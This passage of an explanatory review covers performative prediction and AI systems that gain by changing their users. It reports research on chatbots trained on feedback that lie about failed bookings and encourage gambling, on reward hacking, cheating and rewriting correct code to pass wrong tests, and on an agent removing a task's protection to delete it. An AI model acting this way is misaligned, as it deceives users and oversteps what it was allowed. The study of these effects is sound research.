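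A hypothetical example shows the effect on the score. A hospital has 100 high-risk and 100 low-risk patients. When doctors treat everyone, 60 of the high-risk patients and 20 of the low-risk patients die. The model labels the two groups correctly, and the doctors stop treating the high-risk group because they decide treatment is futile. Deaths then rise to 80 in the high-risk group and stay at 20 in the low-risk group.

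A common measure of such a model is the *AUC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. When doctors treated everyone, there were 80 deaths and 120 survivors, which makes 9,600 pairs. The model ranks 4,800 of them correctly and ties on 4,000, so

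AUC = (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600 = 0.71

After the change, 100 people die, 20 more than before, and 100 survive. Of the 10,000 pairs of one person who died and one who survived, the model ranks 6,400 correctly and ties on 3,200, so its AUC rises to 0.80 despite the additional deaths.

Depending on the circumstances, a rising AUC can also be good news. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in a simple setting with two groups of patients, where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one:

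| Before the model | With the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors treat no one | They treat only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Doctors treat everyone | They treat only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Doctors treat no one | They treat only low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Doctors treat everyone | They treat only low-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

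The invented hospital is in the last row. An example of the first row is a hospital that starts giving a useful drug to people at high risk of a heart attack. Fewer of them have heart attacks, so the two groups become harder to tell apart and the AUC falls. A manager who looked only at the AUC might withdraw a model that was saving lives. The table assumes the simple setting, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave more varied treatment policies to later work.

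*Calibration* is another common check. A model is calibrated if, among patients it gives a 60% risk of death, 60% die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on old records stays calibrated after deployment only if it did not change treatment in a way that affected outcomes. So a model loses its calibration whether it helps patients or harms them. In the invented hospital, the model predicted 60 deaths in the high-risk group and 80 occurred, so the staff can at least see that something has changed.

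Developers usually respond to lost calibration by retraining the model. The new model gives the high-risk group an 80% risk, doctors still withhold treatment, and 80 patients die. The model is calibrated again and performatively stable. Its average squared error is 0.16, compared with 0.20 when doctors treated everyone. Because the loss measures how predictable the deaths are rather than how many occur, even minimizing performative risk would select this model over the old arrangement.

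The paper's evidence is a proof and a numerical experiment, so it doesn't show how often this happens in real hospitals. In the experiment, harmful models sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUC under ordinary treatment effects. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review, cites medical research in which self-fulfilling resuscitation decisions affected survival. It also describes the reverse problem, in which a hospital predicts which patients will have to return after discharge and gives them extra care, so fewer return. If the hospital then retrains the model on those successes, the new model may underestimate the risk for patients who don't get the extra care.

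Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some carers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other carers' patients.

### Forecasts for each possible action

Sometimes no forecast can be right, because the forecast itself changes the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid example. Policymakers introduce social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above 50%, and distancing always prevents them. A forecast of 90% therefore leads to few cases, while a forecast of 10% leads to many.

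The forecaster can avoid this problem by making a *conditional forecast* for each action: many cases without distancing, and few cases with it. Policymakers read both and choose distancing, and few cases follow, as predicted in the second forecast. The public response no longer makes the forecast wrong, because each forecast specifies the response it assumes.

Forecasting the outcome for a given action works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and the action and the outcome have no hidden common cause. Then, once we know the action, the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which variables can influence which others, this separation between forecast and outcome is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct forecast exists. Without it, a correct forecast may still exist by luck in a particular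 case.

A forecast conditional on government policy can still change the outcome if it affects people directly. Suppose a forecast of cases without official distancing frightens people into staying at home. The number of cases then depends on the forecast, even though the government has done nothing. The forecaster can add people's own behaviour to the conditions if someone can measure it.

Hidden common causes are harder to notice. Suppose 50 of the 100 high-risk patients are frail, which the doctors can see but the records don't show. With treatment, 45 of the frail patients and 15 of the others die. If doctors treat everyone, 60% of the treated patients die. If a pessimistic forecast leads them to treat only the patients who aren't frail, 30% of those treated die. The treatment is the same in both cases, but the forecast has changed who receives it. Recording frailty and adding it to the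 conditions would solve the problem.

In lending, this remedy can be only partial. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, a bank could forecast default separately for each interest rate, which might account for the effect of the rate. But it would not account for applicants who change their finances to get a better prediction.

A conditional forecast also needs data on actions that people may never have taken. The invented hospital has always treated everyone, so its records contain the 60% death rate with treatment but not the 80% rate without it, which the doctors needed to know beforehand. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore suggest building models to predict outcomes under a given treatment, rather than under whatever treatment doctors happened to give.

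Even when a correct forecast exists, the usual scoring methods may not reward it. A *proper scoring rule* gives a forecaster the best expected score for an honest forecast, as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of dying with treatment and will certainly die without it. An honest forecaster says so, the doctors treat, and her expected squared error is 0.25. If she claims instead that death is certain with treatment and 99% likely without it, the doctors withhold treatment, so her false claim about treatment is never tested. The patient dies, and the forecaster's squared error is 0.0001.

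Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary proper scoring rules fail in general here, and they offer two repairs. One pays the forecaster partly according to how well the decision turns out, and works if the separation condition holds. The other scores only the gap between the forecast and the distribution that it induces. For a yes-or-no event with forecast f and true probability p, the expected squared error is

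(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term is smaller when the event is more predictable, so a forecaster can reduce it by influencing the event. The corrected score keeps only the first term. Estimating that term takes two independent outcomes under the same forecast, y₁ and y₂, each 0 or 1. The product (f − y₁)(f − y₂) equals (f − p)² on average. With this score, the exaggerated 75% forecast for the coin scores worse than the accurate one.

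### Much theory and few field tests

Researchers have extended the theory in many directions since 2020. Fybish and Susnjak's review includes 84 works, chosen from 724 search results. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe convergence results for models that update after each data point, for some non-convex losses, and for settings where several organisations' models affect the same population. With several organisations, retraining can settle or become chaotic, depending on the conditions.

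Other extensions drop the assumption that people respond at once. In one version, only a fixed share of the population adapts in each period. Suppose the music service moves its forecast from 0 to 1, which will eventually raise average jazz listening from 1 hour to 1.25. If a fifth of listeners adapt each month, the average after one month is only 1.05 hours.

Field evidence is scarce. To measure a distribution map directly, an organisation would have to deploy many models in turn and record the data that each induces. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no one who has done this. It would be expensive and sometimes unethical, and borrowers might take years to adapt to each model. Most experiments therefore add a programmed response to a real dataset, as in the credit simulation. The main exceptions are a few studies that use real data from cases where a prediction changes only the outcome and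 not the recorded features, such as when a school gives extra help to students whom a model expects to drop out. Performative prediction isn't the main subject of these studies, and their datasets aren't public.

This also limits how useful retraining is in practice for finding an equilibrium. Convergence can take many rounds, each with plenty of data. That is easy in a simulation and plausible for traffic, which may settle within hours of a change in the app. A bank making loans may not have time for even a few rounds before the economy changes.

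### Equilibrium or continuing engagement

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) argue in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* that equilibrium is the wrong goal for most applied machine learning. Drawing on fifteen years of work with governments, they call for "continuous institutional engagement, not equilibrium-seeking". They treat the model, the staff who act on it and the institution around them as one system that keeps changing along with the people it serves. Because this year's best model may not be the best next year, they see little point in searching for a permanent optimum.

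De Unánue and Sobrino propose instead to judge a model by whether deploying it has the effects that the institution intends. The model only has to do better than the institution's current practice. They want the people affected by a system to choose its goals, and engineers to test it on data from a later period than the training data. One of their examples is a system for reducing the number of people in jail before trial. Its developers compared it with the rule that court services already used, and De Unánue and Sobrino report that it led to a smaller and more equitable jail population.

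Comparison with current practice is a better standard for the invented hospital. A search for a stable model, or for the lowest prediction loss, would select the model despite the 20 extra deaths. A comparison with current practice would reject it because it leads to 100 deaths instead of 80. An equilibrium analysis could also reject the model if someone added deaths to the loss function, but only because they had first asked what the hospital wanted. In the jazz example, the first retraining lowers the risk from 0 to −0.75, and the service might reasonably stop there rather than pursue the remaining 0.25.

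However, nobody can observe current practice once a new model has replaced it. De Unánue and Sobrino reject comparisons with a world without the model for the same reason. The court's previous jail population becomes a poor baseline if crime or bail law changes. To keep a current baseline, an institution needs some offices to continue the old practice for a while, like the carers without access in van Amsterdam and colleagues' trial.

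Engagement also doesn't reveal the cumulative effect of repeated changes. A team that corrects its forecast every month could produce the sequence 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24 and so on, and treat each swing as new information about the world. Equilibrium analysis would show that the team's own corrections cause the swings, and that averaging the last two rounds of data would stop them. The analysis requires an estimate of how strongly people respond, which has to come from deployments, so the team would have to record what happened after each change.

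## Whether a system gains by changing its environment

In the jazz-forecasting example, the service could have improved its score by changing its listeners more. Retraining never led it to do so, but a different training method might have. So when a system changes its environment, we also need to know whether the change raises its score and whether training pushes the system towards making it.

### Four explanations for one effect

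Suppose the music service notices that its recommender lists a lot of jazz and that listeners' tastes are narrowing towards jazz. A varied list would score 0.30 this month and 0.30 next month. A jazz-heavy list scores only 0.28 this month. There are four possible explanations:

- The effect is *accidental*. Listeners with narrower tastes are no easier to predict, so the jazz-heavy list scores 0.28 next month too.
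- The effect is an *unpursued gain*. Narrower tastes raise next month's score to 0.34, but training counts only this month's clicks, so it favours the varied list. The jazz is there for some other reason, such as a bias in the old log.
- The effect is *rewarded*. Training counts both months, and the jazz-heavy list wins by 0.62 to 0.60. Training makes such lists more common, even if nothing in the recommender represents a change of taste.
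- The effect is *selected*. The recommender predicts how each list would change a listener's tastes, and chooses jazz because of that prediction.

A click log looks the same in all four cases, so engineers need experiments to tell them apart.

| Question | Experiment | Answer is yes if |
|---|---|---|
| Does the effect raise the score? | Give random groups of listeners varied or jazz-heavy lists for a month, then use one recommender for everyone | The jazz group is easier to predict in the second month |
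| Does training reward it? | Retrain with no credit for later clicks | The new recommender lists less jazz |
| Does the system select it for the gain? | Without retraining, give the recommender the information that a listener is about to leave the service | It stops listing extra jazz for that listener |

The last experiment works only if the situation is new to the recommender. If its training data included many departing listeners, it could have learned to show them varied lists without predicting anything about their tastes.

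*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced terms for several of these distinctions. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own outputs. It can be desirable, as when a collision alarm leads to fewer collisions. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would learn the behaviour at above-chance rates. Otherwise it is *hidden*. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. By these definitions, a recommender pursues the incentive in both the rewarded and the selected case, so the terms don't distinguish a trained habit from a choice based on a prediction.

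### Drawing the paths that an objective rewards

Before training anything, engineers can draw a *causal influence diagram* to check whether an objective could reward an effect. This is a graph whose arrows represent causes and never form a loop. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) divides its nodes into actions, utilities (here, the score) and everything else. If the score counts both months, the music service's diagram has two paths:

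- list → this month's clicks → score
- list → next month's tastes → next month's clicks → score

The recommended list affects users' tastes, and their tastes affect the score, so the objective can reward the recommender for changing tastes. This is an *instrumental control incentive*. If the score counts only this month's clicks, the list no longer affects the score through tastes.

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives graphical criteria for incentives to control a variable, in diagrams with a single decision. It also corrects an earlier definition, which counted any variable that an agent would gain from controlling, even if none of its available actions could affect it. For example, a music recommender might gain from rain because people may listen to more music when it rains. Under the corrected definition, it has no incentive to control the weather,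 because the diagram has no arrow from its recommendations to the rain.

The answer depends on drawing the right arrows in the causal diagram, and data may not show which arrows are right. *Agent Incentives* (2021) describes pairs of diagrams that imply the same joint distribution of the variables under every policy, although only one diagram in each pair gives the correct incentives. Engineers need other causal knowledge to choose between them, for example from an experiment that changes an intermediate variable directly.

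A path in the diagram also shows only that an incentive is possible. If narrower tastes raised next month's score to 0.31 instead of 0.34, the diagram would be the same, but the jazz-heavy list would total 0.59 and no longer have the highest total.

One possible remedy, based on the diagram, is to score each list on the tastes that would have developed under a default list. If the jazz-heavy list scores 0.28 a month on unchanged tastes, its total falls to 0.56 and it loses. The service would then need a good estimate of how tastes would have developed under the default list.

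Even a correct diagram describes the objective, not the trained model. Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner may never pursue an existing incentive, perhaps because it has too little data. They also showed that a learner can pursue an incentive that its training objective was meant to exclude.

### Two small tests for hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner can be expected to pursue any incentive its training reveals. In each, a learner can do better later by doing worse now, and it passes if it ignores this opportunity.

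The first is a prediction problem. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best predictions are both zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes σ² from it at the next step, where σ² is the variance of the other number. This lowers the total expected error over the two steps if σ² is more than 0.25.

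The second is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages a reward of 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, which should make the learner maximize only its current reward and therefore defect.

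Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added an *outer loop*, a second training process that adjusts the first. This process, population-based training, trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and slightly changes the learning rates. The reward rule stayed the same and the inner learners remained short-sighted, but large populations often failed. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between replacements.

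One reason is that the outer loop evaluates a learner after its earlier choices have taken effect. A learner that keeps defecting scores well once and then badly, so the outer loop tends to replace it. The researchers tested this explanation with a different outer loop, which adjusted the learners to maximise their total reward over each interval. The learners came to cooperate only when the interval was longer than one step.

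Population-based training could fail even with one-step intervals, which suggested a second cause. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time, so it tends to cooperate when rewards are higher. The researchers tested this without an outer loop, using Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards. If both previous moves were equally common, defection would average 0 and cooperation −0.5. But if the learner usually repeats its last move, its estimates move towards −0.5 for defection and 0 for cooperation. The researchers chose a favourable starting state and gave the learner one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. In 10 of 30 runs, it went on cooperating most of the time. Without this setup, it always learned to defect.

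### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* as a remedy. They ran several copies of the environment and moved each learner to a different copy at every step. A learner that cooperated improved the next reward of the learner that replaced it. Its own next reward depended on another learner's move, so cooperation no longer gave it an advantage over its competitors.

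This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, and the Q-learning runs stopped failing. But with ten learners and one-step intervals, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. The method also assumes that the copies don't influence each other. A music service could try it by switching each listener to a different recommender every day, but listeners who share songs with friends would cause the copies to influence each other.

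Context swapping did not work in the researchers' more realistic simulation, a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Whenever the recommender put an article at the top, the type of user who saw it became more interested in similar articles. Users also became more or less likely to return, depending on how much the article interested them. Training rewarded the recommender only for predicting the next click, and the outer loop selected among 20 recommenders by accuracy.

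With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, and who used the site and what they liked changed faster too. Users' interests also changed more overall. The outer loop was associated with larger changes only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, and with smaller changes among less accurate ones. Context swapping made no significant difference to the shift when there was an outer loop, and it slowed learning when there wasn't. Krueger and colleagues believe the method was unsuitable because the copies developed different audiences, so the best recommendations in one were no longer the best in another.

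These results date from 2020 and come from toy environments. The researchers programmed the simulated news site to change its users under any recommender, but a change in the training procedure alone increased the effect. This shows that engineers can't rule out a hidden incentive by reading the reward rule, though it doesn't show how often real recommenders exploit one.

### Training on users' reactions

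Later work trained language models on feedback from users, who can respond in many more ways than a simulated news reader. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues used simulated users, mostly played by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The chatbot began as a copy of the same model, which had already been trained to be safe. In each round, the simulated users rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the chatbot towards the top sixteenth of conversations and away from the bottom sixteenth, and repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

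The chatbot began to behave harmfully within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, since they couldn't see the error. It also learned to encourage people who wanted to drink or gamble. In another setting, its advice made undecided users more likely to do something harmful, because those who did it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation higher. The researchers acknowledge that parts of this set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails.

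In a more realistic version of the therapy-style conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and to encourage only them. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of flattery and toxicity. A static evaluation with few or no such users would therefore miss the problem.

Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect, even when they made up 75% of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from training worked better but sometimes backfired. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

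Training clearly rewarded these behaviours, but it is less clear whether the chatbot selected them for their effect on ratings. Its replies changed with the user's described character, but the same pattern would appear if it had only learned to associate certain descriptions with certain replies. When the researchers let it reason before answering, it often showed a willingness to manipulate users, supposedly for their own good. However, written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

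The experiment also worked on Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are now old and small, and there seems to be no direct replication on newer ones. The closest later experiment is in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the choices of 20 simulated customers, voters or social media users. Harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, often from a low base. With one training method, disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% in Qwen's social media posts but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% in Llama's. Popularity and honesty therefore don't always conflict, even in closely matched experiments.

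In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot for Meta that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted heart reactions. They tested each version on at least a million live prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (baseline) | 0.72% |
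| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Because only the weight varied, this is good evidence that the objective rewarded the goodbyes. It doesn't show that the chatbot predicted users' reactions, or even that the extra goodbyes caused the extra hearts, since the chatbot's tone also became more cheerful. The absolute increase in hearts was also small, from about 0.1% of messages to 0.128%.

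### Feedback without retraining

A language model can be part of a feedback loop even while its parameters stay fixed. It posts a message or runs a command, which changes something outside the model, and a description of the result becomes part of its next input. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies *in-context reward hacking*, a term from Pan and colleagues (2024). It occurs when repeated feedback makes a model's behaviour more helpful for its stated goal but less safe than it was at the first step.

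In one of their experiments, models repeatedly rewrote tweets to increase engagement, which another model estimated. Toxicity tended to grow in 76% of GPT-4's runs, 85% of Llama-3.1-405B's and 55% of GPT-3.5's. Without any real trend, toxicity would still rise in roughly half of the runs by chance, so the GPT-3.5 result is weak evidence by itself. The researchers also ran the models as agents with simulated tools. In one example, an agent that had to delete a list of tasks tried to remove the protection from one of them so it could delete that too. A model acting as judge found unsafe behaviour in 22% of GPT-4's runs. We can't tell from this how much of the unsafe behaviour the feedback caused, because an agent can also act unsafely at its first step.

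As a remedy, Wan and colleagues have the model write safety rules for the task before it starts, then generate, combine and rank several possible answers. For GPT-4, this reduced the share of runs with growing toxicity to 37% and the share with unsafe tool use to 7%.

Feedback can mislead a model even if the model's output changes nothing outside the conversation. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models incorrect test results for programs the models had written. Some models rewrote a correct program to pass the incorrect test.

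If an agent keeps a memory, the loop can continue from one task to the next. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B write notes summarising its strategies over three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without these notes and 54.4% with them. The notes were about programming, so the drop looks more like an accident than a change that helped the agent score higher.

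In a separate test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory linked some action to good ratings. For example, a customer service agent's records showed that refunds made people happy, and it began to offer refunds that nobody had requested. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that had earned good ratings but harmed the user or the business. The researchers designed the cases to elicit this behavior, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often it happens in normal use. An agent can also store grades that it gave itself. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) explains that these grades act like rewards once they affect which memories the agent reuses.

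*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested newer models on word games in series of ten, where they could cheat by finding the hidden solution. Three of the five models cheated, often after several honest games, and a model that had cheated once almost always did so again. The paper calls cheating "addictive", but a model might also repeat the trick because it now knows where the solution is, or because some runs were more prone to cheating from the start. Erasing the model's memory after it first cheats would help to show how much that memory contributes to later cheating.

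### Does a short horizon remove the incentive?

If a system gets no credit for later results, it may seem to have nothing to gain from changing its environment. There is some evidence for this. Krueger and colleagues' ordinary learners, which they rewarded only for the current step, almost always ignored the opportunity to improve later ones. But the same learners often failed once an outer loop selected among them, and Q-learning sometimes failed without one. A short horizon in the reward rule is therefore no guarantee of short-sighted behaviour. (The formal analysis of horizon length belongs with changing preferences, in the next section.)

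A system with a short horizon can still gain from effects that pay off immediately. The conversations in Williams and colleagues' study lasted only one or two turns. In the therapy-style setting, the chatbot could earn a high rating with a single reply by exploiting a weakness the user already had. In the advice setting, it changed what the user did between turns. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, but training was unstable at that length, so this doesn't show that longer horizons are safe.

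The way companies choose which model to release can lengthen the horizon without their noticing. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 generations of chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, developed with data from real users. In seven-day trials, 7 of 8 newly deployed models increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure. These gains could come from better conversations, from changes in users' habits during the week, or from both. If a company keeps whichever model increases engagement most over seven days, it selects for anything that raises engagement within that week, even if training scored each reply separately.

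## Evaluating a system that changes its users' preferences

It is hard to evaluate a system by user satisfaction when the system can change what satisfies its users. Suppose Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for fast food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, so it learns to soothe her worries about health, which satisfies her more than encouragement to eat well. A year later, she eats fast food without guilt and gives the assistant the highest rating, although it has failed badly by her original standards. Asking her more often won't resolve the conflict, because both judgments are accurate about what she wanted at the time.

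*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to introduce a model of this problem.

### Rewards that depend on a state of mind

An ordinary Markov decision process has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a whole family of them. Their *dynamic-reward MDP* has five parts:

- a set S of states s of the outside world
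- a set Θ of reward parameters θ, each standing for a state of mind
- a set A of actions a
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the chance of each next state and next state of mind together
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each θ, which gives the value that a person in that state of mind would put on the step from s to s′

The transition function lets a single action change both the world and the person. The reward functions also let a person in one state of mind judge what happens to her in another. For example, she can judge her own drunk driving when she is sober.

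A state of mind here includes anything that affects someone's judgement of the system, such as values, beliefs or hunger. Carroll and colleagues would prefer to model beliefs and passing moods separately, but they group them together because current methods for learning what people want can't reliably separate them. So if a user's θ changes, her values may have changed, or the system may have misled her about the facts.

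### Two Bobs

A policy is *optimal with respect to θ* if it maximises the expected total of R_θ over the horizon, the number of steps H that the objective counts. The problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every state of mind the person could reach.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob wants the system never to show him the theories, even when he would believe them, while influenced Bob wants it always to show them. The rewards per step are as follows, with the values for doing nothing taken from a second example that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.

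| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's judgement | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob's judgement | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob's best policy is never to show the content, and influenced Bob's is always to show it, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

One common approach is to score each step by the judgement of the person as he is at that step. This is *real-time reward*. A recommender trained to maximise total clicks uses something like it, because each click reflects the user's state of mind when he clicks. Bob starts in his natural state, so the first dose of conspiracy theories scores −100. After that he is a believer, and each further dose scores 100. The totals are

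- always show: −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200
- always do nothing: 10H

| Horizon H | Do nothing | Always show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

At every horizon above 2, the system scores higher by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

Replacing natural Bob's −100 with a larger penalty would not settle the comparison, because influenced Bob could raise his own rewards in response, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this could go on forever. Someone who defends real-time reward could argue that the penalty should grow with the horizon if natural Bob dreads years of believing nonsense. Over ten steps, doing nothing would win if his penalty for the first dose were more than 800, but only until influenced Bob raised his rewards enough.

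Adding the two Bobs' rewards together is also a problem, because the rewards may not be on the same scale. In another of the paper's examples, a person in the first state of mind gives 5 for inaction and 0 for influence. In the second, he gives 25 for inaction and 20 for influence. He prefers inaction in both. Yet maximising real-time reward means choosing influence at every step but the last, because influence puts him in the state where all his rewards are higher. Over ten steps, this earns 185, compared with 50 for inaction throughout. A music service could make the same mistake if one of two policies made listeners rate more generously. Their average rating would rise even if every listener, generous or not, preferred the other policy.

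The same table of rewards also describes Diana, who is lying tired on the couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want nudges. Once she is energised, she wants them, including for times when she is tired. Many people would trust Diana's preferences after the influence but Bob's preferences before it. A rule that uses only the rewards and transitions can't support both judgments, because the rewards and transitions are the same in the two cases. Other facts could separate the cases, such as whether Diana signed up for the trainer or whether the videos deceived Bob, but the evaluators would have to decide that those facts matter and collect them.

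### Adding preferences to the state

Engineers could try to handle this with the ordinary model by adding θ to the state, which becomes (s, θ), and letting a single reward function depend on both parts. A recommender that tracks Bob's state of mind can predict his clicks better, and the rules for how he changes can stay fixed.

The engineers still have to assign a reward to each step. Bob values the step that turns natural Bob into influenced Bob at −100 before the change and 100 after it. The enlarged state contains both states of mind, but it doesn't determine which number to use. If the engineers use the current θ by default, they have chosen real-time reward, and the system will show Bob the conspiracy theories.

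Carroll and colleagues accept the mathematical part of the objection and prove a general version of it. Once someone has chosen a rule U that scores each complete history of states, states of mind and actions, an ordinary MDP can express the same problem by storing the history in the state and giving U's score as the reward at the end. This works equally well whether U follows natural Bob or influenced Bob, so the construction doesn't help us choose between them.

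Another suggestion is to find out what Bob truly wants and use that throughout. Engineers would have to correct his answers for every bias, or question him when he was calm, impartial and fully informed. Carroll and colleagues doubt that either is possible in practice, because correcting biased answers requires assumptions about the biases, and nobody can reach the ideal state of mind. They also doubt that a single true answer always exists.

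### When influence pays

People change even without AI, so a system's influence has to be defined relative to a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use an *inaction policy*, which always does nothing. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over the sequences of states of mind that a person could go through under this policy. A policy influences the person's reward function if it produces a different distribution. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person's reward function.

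The word "every" makes the definition strict. If natural Bob valued inaction at 0 instead of 10, the two policies would tie at a horizon of 2, so there would be no influence incentive, although training could still produce the policy that influences him.

The definition is broad in that it includes side effects, unlike the definition of instrumental control incentives in the previous section. Suppose an objective rewards a system only for behaving as randomly as possible. The system gains nothing from changing anyone's mind, but if random behaviour does change people's minds, the objective still creates an influence incentive. The definition also covers influence that is good for people, as when a tutor gets a child interested in mathematics.

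Carroll and colleagues prove that real-time reward creates an incentive to influence the person under fairly simple conditions. The model must be finite and contain no randomness. The person must have two possible states of mind, moving from the first to the second only if the system takes a particular action in a state it can reach, and never moving back. Some policy must also earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than any policy could earn without it. Under these conditions, every optimal policy influences the person if the horizon is long enough.

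This is because influencing someone lowers the system's reward once but raises it at every later step. If changing someone loses 1,000 points and then brings 1 extra point per step, the system makes up the loss after 1,000 steps. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, since doing nothing returns him to his natural state, but the totals above show the same thing directly. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the person is better off, because it compares only the rewards he gives in each state of mind.

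### What a longer horizon changes

Researchers had given conflicting advice about whether the shortest horizon is the safest, as the theorem might suggest. Carroll and colleagues reconcile this advice by separating three effects.

A longer horizon lets training reward slower kinds of influence. If it takes ten conversations to change someone's politics, training on episodes of nine conversations can never reward the result. A longer horizon also leaves more time for the gains from influence to outweigh the losses, as in Bob's case, where three steps are enough and two are not. But it can also include long-term losses that a shorter horizon leaves out, which makes some kinds of influence less rewarding.

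Clickbait is their example of the last effect. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the site less. Using invented numbers, suppose a trusting reader gives the system a reward of 3 for clickbait and 2 for real news. One piece of clickbait permanently disillusions her, after which she gives 0 for clickbait and 1 for news. A system with a one-step horizon shows her clickbait first, because 3 is more than 2. It then gets 1 on each later visit by showing news, for a total of 12 over ten visits. Showing her news every time would have earned 20.

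So even the shortest possible horizon can reward influence. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

If the number of visits is fixed, a longer horizon doesn't entirely remove the incentive to show clickbait. With ten visits to plan for, the best policy is to show news nine times and clickbait on the last visit, for a total of 21. A system that looks two visits ahead and makes a new plan at each visit keeps showing news, because it always plans to leave clickbait until the next visit. "Horizon" can mean either the length of the episode or how far ahead the system looks, and the two can produce different behaviour.

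Lengthening the horizon to prevent one kind of influence can introduce another. A recommender that plans over months might stop using clickbait but learn to make its service addictive. Testing one short horizon and one long one also doesn't rule out influence at horizons in between. In one of the paper's constructed examples, inaction earns 1 per step. Influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so an engineer who checked horizons of 5 and 20 would find no incentive for it.

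It can even be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. Suppose a video site always recommends the video with the highest predicted watch time for the rest of the session, which Carroll and colleagues say YouTube did in 2016. That watch time depends partly on later recommendations, so the system may be less short-sighted than it seems from choosing one video at a time. The site collects data under its current policy, retrains the predictor on them, and then uses the new predictions to choose videos. Repeating this is a standard method for finding the best long-term policy. If the predictions are accurate enough, the system optimises watch time over the whole session. We don't know how far this goes in practice, because real sites' users and catalogues change and the sites often rearrange lists for variety.

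### Eight choices of judge

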